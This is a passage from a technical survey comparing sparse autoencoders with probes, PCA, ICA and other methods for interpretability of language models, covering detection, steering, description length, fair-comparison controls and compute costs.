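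Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline called an attention probe, which has two trained vectors, q and v. It gives each token a weight that depends on q · x, where x is the token's activation, then uses those weights to average v · x over the tokens. In their comparison on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when they and the baselines used only the last token. Pooling the latents over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, and adding attention probes to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain from pooling therefore came from the weak baseline. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes this as a pattern in which early results looked promising for SAEs until they found a strong baseline.

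### Harmful intent and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In a March 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied one practical task in more depth. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect whether a user intends harm. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (texts meant to trick a model into complying) to harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used new sources of requests, new jailbreaks and new innocent versions.

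A linear probe classified familiar kinds of data perfectly and had an AUC above 0.999 on new kinds. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and worked on held-out examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with few inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. To find the cause, they also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. This probe's AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on the new kinds, so the SAE had discarded some of the information that generalizes best. They also considered other explanations. For example, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would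 have no small set of latents for it.

The linear probe was so close to perfect that an SAE could hardly have beaten it on this test. But an SAE could have matched it, which would have been enough to encourage the team, who were looking for any task on which SAEs were competitive.

In the same update, the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Besides the probing result, Smith and colleagues cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and unlearning, known flaws such as feature absorption, and the small number of convincing successes. They planned to keep SAEs as a tool and thought them most promising for investigating puzzling model behavior.

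### Detection and steering in *AxBench*

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering in *AxBench*. They took lists of 500 concepts from the written descriptions of latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. This should have helped the SAEs if the descriptions were accurate. For each concept, they generated texts with and without it, so they didn't need human annotators to label the texts.

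In detection, difference-in-means and linear probes had an average AUC of about 0.94, and asking a language model whether the concept was present gave about 0.93. The SAE latent whose description matched the concept scored about 0.70, and PCA scored about 0.65. When Wu and colleagues used the labels to choose the latent instead, the SAE's score rose to about 0.92, so most of its shortfall came from choosing the latent by its description.

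For steering, the model answers an instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives the answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. The table gives results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA finetunes the model through small additions to its weights, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues proposed, learns a steering direction from examples.

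| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE, latent with matching description | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The lowest overall score above zero is 1, for an answer with three grades of 1. The SAE-steered answers averaged 0.19, so at least 81% of them got a zero on at least one of the three grades.

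PCA, an unsupervised method that needs less compute than SAEs, scored only about 0.1 at steering, so the SAEs beat it at both tasks. The "simple baselines" that beat SAEs used labels or plain instructions, much as a supervised method did in *MIB*. Linear probes were among the best at detection but also scored only about 0.1 at steering, so a direction that separates two groups of texts well evidently doesn't always make a model produce the concept.

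Prompting has an advantage here because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That advantage doesn't explain why difference-in-means also beat the SAEs, since both of those methods steer by changing activations along one direction. But difference-in-means led only slightly in layer 31, and both methods scored poorly.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many of the latents in *AxBench* were the wrong ones to steer with. A latent's description usually comes from the text that activates it, and this may differ from what the latent makes the model write. They measure the second property with an output score, which takes three steps:

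1. Multiply the latent's atom by the model's output weights, after normalizing it, to find the 20 tokens it should promote most.
2. Amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience,".
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

Computing a latent's output score, which measures its effect on the model's output, takes one run of the model and no labelled data. A latent for "hair" scored 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another latent activated on the word "primary" but scored almost zero, and amplifying it had no effect until the model began to repeat "school". Few latents scored highly both for matching their input and for affecting the output.

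Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test from *AxBench*, keeping only latents above a minimum output score.

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE scores, which brings SAEs close to LoRA. But their scores were already higher than the published ones without any filter, possibly because they used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. In layer 31, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the rise from 0.14 to 0.47. In layer 20, most of the rise comes from the filter.

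The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the baselines' averages cover all the concepts. In an earlier test on randomly chosen latents, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. Filtering doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept if its latent is among those removed. Scoring the baselines on only the remaining concepts would show how much of the gap the filter really closes.

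Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. They kept the best latent-tag pairs, up to 50 per forum. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference, which suggests that accurate labels account for most of the improvement.

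However, some of that improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, and the LoRA score in the comparison comes from the original ones. Jørgensen and Hansen respond that SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the grade for including the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well, but weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good latent for a target chosen in advance, because they picked the best matches from a long list of tags.

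The 2025 LoRA score is also a low target. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the *AxBench* concepts for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, with the learning rate chosen by steering score. An SAE that matches the 2025 score therefore still scores well below carefully tuned LoRA.

Other work from 2026 confirms that choosing latents is difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behavior are not the best set to steer with, and suggests adding related latents that resemble a probe's direction. This may work better, but it makes SAE steering depend on the supervised method it is competing with. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict how strongly a latent must be amplified from how close its atom is to other atoms.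 The rank correlation was at most about 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model than Gemma 2, the distances predicted only whether a latent would steer at all.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

*Position* defends SAEs differently, accepting that they are worse at acting on known concepts. It distinguishes tasks that start from a concept, such as detecting it or steering towards it, from tasks whose answer is a concept, such as finding what makes people click on a news headline. For the headline task, an SAE turns each headline into a short list of active latents, a researcher looks for latents that predict clicks, and a language model describes them. The answer might be something as familiar as surprise, but the researcher did not know beforehand that it mattered, and training a probe for surprise would have required someone to think of it first.

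Another example is finding which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers or completes a poem. *Position* cites this work and the study of headlines as successes for SAEs, and classes the results on probing, steering and unlearning as tests on known concepts.

The distinction fits the evidence well, but it doesn't show that discovery requires an SAE. Probes, prompts and finetuning are poorly suited to discovery because they need a target. PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and clustering work without one, and like an SAE, each returns a list of directions or groups that a language model could describe. SAEs outperform PCA in *AxBench*, but that test uses known concepts, so it is only indirect evidence about discovery.

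Two teams compared SAEs with simpler methods for finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without learning anything about harm. They corrected this and similar faults before running their main test, and the corrections also helped the linear probe. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

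Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find two faults in datasets, then looked for the same faults without SAEs. One was in a dataset of human and ChatGPT-written text, where an SAE latent for punctuation was a good classifier because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading what activated it most.

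The other fault was in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent activated on many sentences that were labelled "grammatical" but were plainly ungrammatical, and logistic regression picked out similar sentences. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, presumably because it had not learned from the wrong labels. The two methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

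So a simpler method found the same faults as an SAE, but only after the researchers had learned from the SAE what to look for. An SAE is also more convenient, since many public latents already have descriptions and a single probe can't separate several faults at once. But the simpler method in both cases was a supervised probe, not an unsupervised decomposition. The closest comparison between an SAE and an unsupervised decomposition is the experiment by Marks and colleagues on professors and nurses, in which latents did better than neurons, but it did not test MLP activations.

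These experiments therefore leave open whether clustering or ICA could achieve the same results. In their 2025 update, Smith and colleagues said it would be worthwhile to find out whether clustering or other dictionary methods could give similar benefits with fewer resources. The headline task would suit such a test because its scoring doesn't require a list of true features. A researcher could run the same procedure with ICA components, clusters and SAE latents, and count how many descriptions from each method predict clicks on new headlines.

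## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A researcher running the headline task with ICA components, clusters and SAE latents would first have to decide how many of each to use. Decisions like this affect nearly every comparison between SAEs and simpler methods. The methods differ in size, sparsity, training data and several other respects, and any of these differences can determine which method performs best, even if the atoms are equally good.

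### Number of atoms and L0

A larger dictionary has more chances to contain a match for any given concept, which is one reason 10,240 SAE latents matched more concepts than 320 neurons did in a protein model. But dictionary sizes are hard to equalize. PCA and ICA cannot return more components than the activations have dimensions, and people don't normally use SAEs that small. *ICA Lens* includes smaller Matryoshka SAEs as a control alongside the full-sized ones.

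ITDA has the opposite problem, because its error threshold determines the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues cropped their dictionaries to a fixed size for the comparison with SAEs. Cropping probably hurts ITDA, since ITDA adds each atom to fix a particular failure and removing atoms brings some of those failures back. They point out that ITDA takes little enough compute to build much larger dictionaries, so matching the methods by compute instead of dictionary size could change the result.

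L0 is easy to set for TopK SAEs and ITDA, which use a fixed number of atoms. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs it depends on a penalty, so a researcher has to train several SAEs and pick the one closest to the target. According to Leask and colleagues, the evaluation that introduced JumpReLU compared SAEs with significantly different L0 for this reason. A safer approach is to measure each method at several values of L0 and compare the curves, as Korznikov and colleagues did with five values from 80 to 320.

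Even an exact match in L0 does not make two codes equally concise. Suppose an SAE with 73,728 latents uses 80 of them for an activation. To record the code, we have to say which 80. The number of ways to choose them is the binomial coefficient C(73,728, 80), and

log₂ C(73,728, 80) ≈ 899 bits

before we write down a single coefficient. The 80 leading principal components need no such bits, because they are the same for every activation. At equal L0, the SAE's code therefore carries about 900 bits that PCA's does not.

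### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send the codes to someone who has the decoder. They call an SAE that minimizes this length at a given accuracy an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle in statistics. For L0 active latents out of D, with B bits per coefficient, they give the upper bound

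description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For the SAE above, the log₂ D part is 1,294 bits. This exceeds 899 because the bound also includes bits that encode the order in which we list the latents, which the receiver does not need.

Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for a non-negative coefficient, and a signed one needs 8. The methods compare as follows on Gemma-2-2B, using those values and the exact bit count for the choice of atoms.

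| Code for one activation | Bits to name the atoms | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leading principal components | 0 | 640 | 640 |
| 80 principal components chosen per token | 497 | 640 | 1,137 |
| SAE, 80 of 73,728 latents | 899 | 560 | 1,459 |
| All 2,304 ICA components | 0 | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| k-means with 73,728 centroids | 16 | 0 | 16 |

For the price of the SAE's code, PCA could send its 182 leading components. (These totals treat all choices of atoms as equally likely. A better code would give shorter names to latents that fire often, and fewer bits to components that vary little.)

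The same count can be used to check the comparison by Delisle and Tan, who gave PCA and SAEs 64 coefficients each. On Gemma-2-2B, using the leading components takes 512 bits, choosing components adaptively takes about 930, and the SAE takes about 995. The SAE left about half as much variance unexplained as adaptive PCA. Their codes are nearly the same length, so the SAE's extra bits are unlikely to explain that gap. The SAE's advantage over the leading components is less certain, because 995 bits would be enough for 124 of them rather than 64.

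Description length can also penalize storing combinations of features as separate atoms, which L0 rewards. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens, independently. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use three latents that never fire together, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Using three latents lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If the two features occur together on 8% of tokens, the three latents take only 0.69 bits per token, so the latent for "both" is worth having. Minimizing L0 alone would favor the three latents in both cases.

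To find the best SAE in practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues take five steps:

1. Set the largest error they will accept, either in the reconstruction or in the model's predictions.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 that all reach it.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the accepted error allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need for it, and add these up.
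5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

A test on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, compared the description lengths of BatchTopK SAEs that all had a mean squared error of about 0.015. After rounding, each non-zero coefficient took about 5 bits. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 used many bits on coefficients, and their atoms were small fragments of digits or dense patterns like those from PCA. In very wide SAEs with a low L0, many bits went to identifying which latents were active, and the atoms looked like whole digits copied from the data. SAEs with intermediate width and L0 gave the shortest description, and their atoms were shaped like pen strokes that several digits could share.

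This result is encouraging, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the atoms by eye and compared SAEs only with one another. They also didn't count the bits needed to send the decoder. Those bits hardly matter for a large language model dataset. Gemma's dictionary of 73,728 atoms has about 170 million entries, which at 8 bits each add under 3 bits per token when spread over 500 million tokens. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so every 1,000 atoms would add about 100 bits per image, and counting those bits would favor narrower dictionaries.

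The GPT-2 example contains a calculation error that exaggerates the SAE's advantage. A public SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations (or 6,144 with sign bits). At the other extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens is given a code length of 13,993 bits. That figure multiplies B by log₂ D, whereas the formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin.

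The SAE in that example also explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact, as they acknowledge. The error therefore has to be equal too, and the choice of error measure matters. In GPT-2's middle layer, Delisle and Tan found that a single principal component explains 97% of the variance, so PCA could meet a 93% target there with one number per activation. Setting the limit on the model's prediction loss instead of on explained variance would avoid this.

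### Training data, layer and site

A comparison can reasonably match training data by giving every method the same tokens or by giving each as many as it can use. Leask and colleagues took the second approach, stopping at 1.2 million tokens because their ITDAs had reached their maximum performance. This fairly tests what each method can eventually do, but it doesn't show which makes better use of a small sample. Giving every method the same data can be just as one-sided, since 200 sentences is far too little text to train an SAE by gradient descent.

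Text length also matters. Leask and colleagues cut their texts at 128 tokens, Korznikov and colleagues at 512, and *ICA Lens* at 1,024. A model often produces its enormous activations at the first position, which is about one token in 128 in the shortest texts and one in 1,024 in the longest. Explained variance measured on short texts can therefore depend more on how well a method reconstructs those few activations.

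The outcome can depend heavily on the layer and site. SAEs had a large lead over ICA in the first layers of Pythia-70M and almost none in the last. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs from the same layers. Two datasets with the same layer number may also contain different vectors. For the last layer of GPT-2, a widely used library returns the residual stream after the final normalization, but *ICA Lens* uses the vector from before it, to stay consistent with the other layers.

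### Computation at use and negative coefficients

ITDA and SAEs may use the same number of atoms, but matching pursuit takes far more computation to find them than an SAE's encoder does. A researcher comparing the atoms themselves should use the same solver for both dictionaries, while one comparing the methods as people would use them should report the computation alongside the score.

Most tests require a rule for handling negative coefficients. Suppose a component is positive on French text and negative on computer code. Setting negative values to zero, as Cunningham and colleagues did for some of their baselines, discards the component's response to code. Keeping the sign can also give misleading results in a test that compares averages. If the concept is "anything other than English prose", the positive values on French and the negative values on code cancel out, and the component looks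 irrelevant.

*ICA Lens* splits each component into a positive and a negative side. This seems the best of the three rules, although it doubles the number of units to choose from, to 4,608 for Gemma. The paper's description of the test mentions the split for ICA and PCA but not for ITDA, whose coefficients can also be negative. If the split was not applied to ITDA, it could account for some of ICA's lead over ITDA.

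### Which examples the scorer sees

Automated interpretability scores depend on which passages the describing model reads and which the judge classifies. Using only the strongest examples can inflate the scores of units that are active much of the time. In a sample of 3.2 million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has 320 active tokens, so its top 20 make up about 6% of them. One side of a principal component may be active on half of all tokens, in which case its top 20 make up only about 0.001% of its active tokens. A description based on those 20 could be accurate for them and wrong nearly everywhere else.

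Korznikov and colleagues wrote descriptions from up to 15 of the passages on which a latent was most active, but tested them on 50 passages with a wide range of activations and 50 on which the latent was inactive. Testing on the full range corrects part of the problem. This test can't be applied directly to PCA or ICA, because each component is positive somewhere in almost every long passage. The experimenter has to choose a threshold below which the component counts as inactive, and that threshold may affect the score as much as the component does.

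Leaving out dead latents, which almost never fire, can also bias a comparison. This made little difference for the frozen baselines because at most about 1% of their latents were dead. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of 4,096 latents, or 11%, so their median describes only the live latents.

### Labels and lucky matches

A method that gets labelled examples has an advantage over one that does not. In *AxBench*, using labels to choose the latent raised the SAE's detection score from about 0.70 to 0.92. But when labels are used to choose one unit out of many thousands, the chosen unit may have scored highest by chance.

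The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If a latent has nothing to do with a label, its correlation with the label over n examples still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 ln m / n)

which is 0.15 for 73,728 latents and 1,000 examples. For a latent that is simply on or off, each half the time, and a label that is positive half the time, a correlation of 0.15 means an accuracy of 57.5%. To reach 69% by luck alone, the search would need a sample of only about 155 examples.

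The accuracy of such a latent falls back to 50% on new examples. SAEBench chooses latents on training data and scores them on held-out text, so this kind of luck cannot explain why SAEs with random atoms or random encoders reach probing accuracies near 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues write that some latents will "inevitably correlate with concept clusters by chance". That chance must come from where the random directions point, not from which examples were sampled.

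A random direction can carry real information about a concept. Suppose activations vary equally in all of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and the average activations for two classes are ten standard deviations apart. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with the line between the averages and classifies about 54% of examples correctly. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.10. The averages are one standard deviation apart along that direction, so its accuracy is 69%, on new examples as well. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, so the classes could be much closer together and still give this accuracy. A large random dictionary therefore scores well because its best latents carry some information about the concept, even without training.

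Researchers may also favor lucky results when they choose a method or setting after seeing its score. Korznikov and colleagues plotted each baseline using its best-performing random initialization, and their summary rows compare the trained SAE with the best of five baselines on each metric. If all five were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.012 too high, a sizable part of the 0.03 gap in probing. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing on validation data and reporting scores on test data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

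### The frozen-baseline checklist

Korznikov and colleagues end their paper with a short protocol for anyone who cites standard scores as evidence that a new SAE design has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE with identical data and hyperparameters. Draw the frozen decoder from the covariance of the activations, and the other two baselines uniformly.
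2. Score all four on the metrics used to argue for the new design.
3. Use several random seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one verdict.

Chanin's audit supports the last two steps. He trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, and a different SAE scored best on single-latent probing for each seed. The rankings from different metrics were also nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, so an overall ranking would depend on which metrics were included.

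The protocol holds atoms, L0 and data equal, which makes it a good test of whether training a particular part of an SAE improves its scores. It does not set a minimum score difference that counts as meaningful. Chanin's thresholds for single runs could be used for this, for example 0.035 for single-latent probing and 0.016 for automated interpretability. Using identical hyperparameters can also make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits a normal SAE may be wrong for a frozen one. At least one baseline run on Llama failed outright.

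More importantly, all three baselines are partly trained SAEs. The protocol includes no PCA, ICA or clustering, no SAE with entirely random weights to show what score counts as zero, and no randomized language model. A new design could pass all four steps and still do no better than a method that takes a few minutes to fit. Adding adaptive PCA and ICA at a matched description length would test this with little compute.

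### What the main comparisons controlled

None of the comparisons below between SAEs and another method holds everything equal. The comparison on image models by Fel, Lubana and colleagues comes closest, using the same data, number of atoms and sparsity for every method. Comparisons with public SAEs usually control the least, because the researchers could not choose how those SAEs were trained.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
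|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: SAEs, PCA, ICA | layer, scorer, number of directions scored; L0 in a control | number of atoms, data for ICA, activation thresholds |
| Delisle and Tan: SAEs, PCA | layer, L0 | number of atoms, bits per code |
| *ICA Lens*: ICA, public SAEs | layer, probing data, number of units in the probe | number of atoms, training tokens, L0 |
| Shafran, Geiger and Geva: semi-NMF, small SAEs | sentences, neurons | where the sparsity applies, suitability of so little data |
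| Fel, Lubana and colleagues: semi-NMF, SAEs | data, number of atoms, share of zero coefficients | how each method finds its coefficients |
| Bricken and colleagues: neurons, latents | layer, site, rater, range of examples | number of units, removal of dead latents |
| Marks and colleagues: neurons, latents | task, ranking method | error terms, each counted as one unit |
| Arora and colleagues: MLP activations, latents | model, task, ranking method | site, number of units, share of units at zero |
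| Mueller and colleagues: standard dimensions, latents | tasks, labels for the mask | number of units the mask can copy |
| Garg and colleagues: clusters, latents | texts, models | how much each removal changes the activation |
| Leask and colleagues: ITDA, SAEs | model, number of atoms after cropping | training tokens, solver, signs, L0 for some SAEs |
| Korznikov and colleagues: trained and frozen SAEs | data, number of atoms, L0, hyperparameters | trainable parts (by design), choice of the best initialization |
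| Heap and colleagues: trained and random models | SAE width, L0, training tokens, scorer | model weights (by design), share of single-token latents |
| Kantamneni and colleagues: SAE probes, ordinary probes | datasets, labels, layer | number of inputs to the classifier |
| Wu and colleagues: SAEs, supervised methods | concepts, layer, judge | use of labels, except where they also chose the latent |

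## What training a dictionary costs and when it pays

A simpler method that scores slightly below an SAE may still be the better choice if it needs a thousandth of the computation. Running the language model to collect activations, storing them, fitting the dictionary, and describing its atoms all take resources. For one layer of a small model, an SAE takes several hundred times as much computation as ICA, but still only about half a day on one GPU. The resources needed are a much bigger obstacle for large models, for complete sets of layers, and for anyone who wants a description of every latent.

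### Operation counts for one layer

Take layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with 73,728 latents, the size that Korznikov and colleagues trained. Its encoder and decoder together have about 3.4 × 10⁸ weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and token, two to compute the output (a multiplication and an addition) and four to compute the gradients. For 500 million tokens, that makes

6 × (3.4 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10⁸) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations

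Computing the covariance matrix for PCA takes about 10¹³ operations for a million activations, or two per activation for each of the matrix's 2,304² entries. Finding the eigenvectors adds very little. Each iteration of ICA takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, twice as many as the covariance matrix, because it passes through all the activations once to compute the component scores and once to update the directions. The GPT-2 fit in *ICA Lens* took 2,741 iterations over 12 layers, about 228 per layer. With 228 iterations, fitting one layer of Gemma would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations.

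Collecting the activations also requires running Gemma. The model has about two billion weights outside its embedding table, and half of them are in the layers up to layer 12. At two operations per weight, collecting one activation there takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations.

| Method | Tokens | Running the model | Fitting | Activations, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 73,728 latents | 500 million | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 4.6 terabytes |
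| ICA, 2,304 components | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 9 gigabytes |
| PCA, 2,304 components | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 9 gigabytes |

In total, the SAE takes about 300 times as many operations as ICA and 1,000 times as many as PCA, mostly because it uses more tokens. If PCA used the same 500 million tokens, running the model would take as many operations as it does for the SAE, and PCA's total would be about half the SAE's. Training the SAE on a million tokens would take fewer operations than fitting ICA, but the SAE would probably be poor, like those that Heap and colleagues trained on so little text for deeper layers.

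Whether collecting activations or training the dictionary takes more compute depends on the size of the model. For a middle layer of Llama 3.1 405B, running the model to collect activations takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and training an SAE with an expansion factor of 32 takes about 10¹¹. A method that needs only a million activations avoids most of the compute spent collecting them. This is how Leask and colleagues could build ITDA dictionaries for that model on a consumer GPU once they had the activations.

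### Describing the atoms

Describing every latent can take more computation than training the SAE. Cunningham and colleagues' scoring procedure uses 15 fragments of 64 tokens per latent, or about 71 million tokens for 73,728 latents. If the models that write and test the descriptions had 70 billion parameters, the total would be about 10¹⁹ operations, five times as many as running Gemma and training the SAE combined.

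ICA has 4,608 component sides to describe, so the same procedure would take about a sixteenth as much, which is still far more than fitting ICA takes. Human labelling is slower. At ten minutes per label, one person would need about 770 hours to label both sides of every ICA component, and more than six years of full-time work to label the SAE.

Researchers can avoid most of the work of describing latents by describing only those that appear in their results. ITDA's atoms come with labels, but these are only a first guess.

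### Reported training times

Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. If that time includes running Gemma, the GPU performed about 47 trillion operations per second, which is plausible for an A100. At a rental price of two dollars an hour, each SAE would cost about $24, a small expense for a research project. A set covering 26 layers, three sites per layer and five levels of sparsity would require 390 SAEs and 4,680 GPU-hours, and would cost more than $9,000.

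Leask and colleagues say that ITDA trains 100 times as fast as an SAE. But on GPT-2 Small, they report 8 minutes for ITDA and two to eight hours for SAEs, which makes ITDA 15 to 60 times as fast. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, so the speedup depends on which size someone would use.

More recent SAEs can take much longer to train. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100 hours for an SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B and 352 hours for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both SAEs used the same expansion factor and the same 80 gigabytes of training text, but the one for the smaller model took about three times as long. Training hours, even from the same project, are therefore a rough guide to how much compute a method needs.

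The compute for a single run also doesn't include the search for good settings. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), which fits a sparse dictionary to activations from 64,093 sentences, needed 20 to 30 minutes per model to collect the activations and about two hours to fit one dictionary. Doing this once for each of seven models would take less than 20 GPU-hours. The whole project took about 350 because it also included different sparsity levels, layers, random seeds and baselines. PCA avoids most of this extra compute.

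### The large public releases

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs to cover whole Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The main release has over 30 million latents. Each SAE saw between 4 and 16 billion tokens, 8 to 32 times as many as in the example above. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

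Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, according to Lieberum et al. (2024), or about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2024). Both figures come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 30,000 times the total for our example SAE.

They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the network take up about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again. Storage therefore makes sense for a team training many SAEs on the same activations, but less sense for someone who already knows the right settings and will train only once.

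The next release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covered Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it required storing about 110 petabytes and training over a trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the first release. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) covers every layer of seven models at two settings each, for a total of 544 SAEs, all on the residual stream.

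Few research groups could pay for any of these. The case for them depends on many people using the result.

### Do researchers reuse public dictionaries?

Researchers do reuse SAEs that others have trained. *AxBench*, Chanin's audit and the circuit study by Arora and colleagues all did so, and Delisle and Tan measured reconstruction error for 44 released SAEs and another six from *Qwen-Scope*. But all of these studies were testing SAEs or comparing them with other methods. Wide use of this kind is weaker evidence of SAEs' value than use that helps researchers learn something about a model.

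Two other examples are of the second kind. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how finetuning changes a model. The Qwen team used its own SAEs to investigate an English response that had Chinese mixed into it. They ranked the latents by activity on that response, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese text. When a dictionary is already available, this method needs only one response and no training.

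However, this is a single example. The Qwen team describes another common way to find latents, by comparing their average activations on texts with and without a property. A researcher with two such sets of texts could compute difference-in-means directly, without an SAE.

Using a released dictionary also means accepting its training choices. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 expect activations that have been centred and normalized, and the Gemma and Llama releases leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* filters out activations with very large norms, but Delisle and Tan note that it doesn't give the exact threshold. A user who misses such a detail may blame the dictionary for errors caused by the input.

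### Rare features and better reconstruction

Finding rare features requires a lot of data and more atoms than PCA or ICA can return. A feature that occurs on one token in a million appears about 500 times in 500 million tokens and 8,000 times in 8 billion, but only about once in the sample that ICA uses.

Using more data and atoms is less certain to recover the rare features. Most of the SAEs in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues missed nearly all of them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts. The others mostly split existing concepts into narrower ones. By this estimate, going from 36,864 to 73,728 latents doubles the compute needed for fitting and adds about 25,000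 new concepts.

Larger SAEs also often do worse on practical tests, because their general latents split or are affected by feature absorption. Researchers have therefore trained SAEs of several sizes and tested each, which takes more compute than training one.

Training one Matryoshka SAE with five nested sizes, up to 65,536 latents, took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE. If training time is proportional to the number of latents, training the five sizes separately would take about 80% longer than training the largest alone, so nesting them saves a modest amount of computation. The larger benefit is in quality. At an L0 of 40, the rate of feature absorption was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, while explained variance was only slightly lower, at 70% rather than 72%. Unlike other designs, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost all the tests as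 the dictionary grew.

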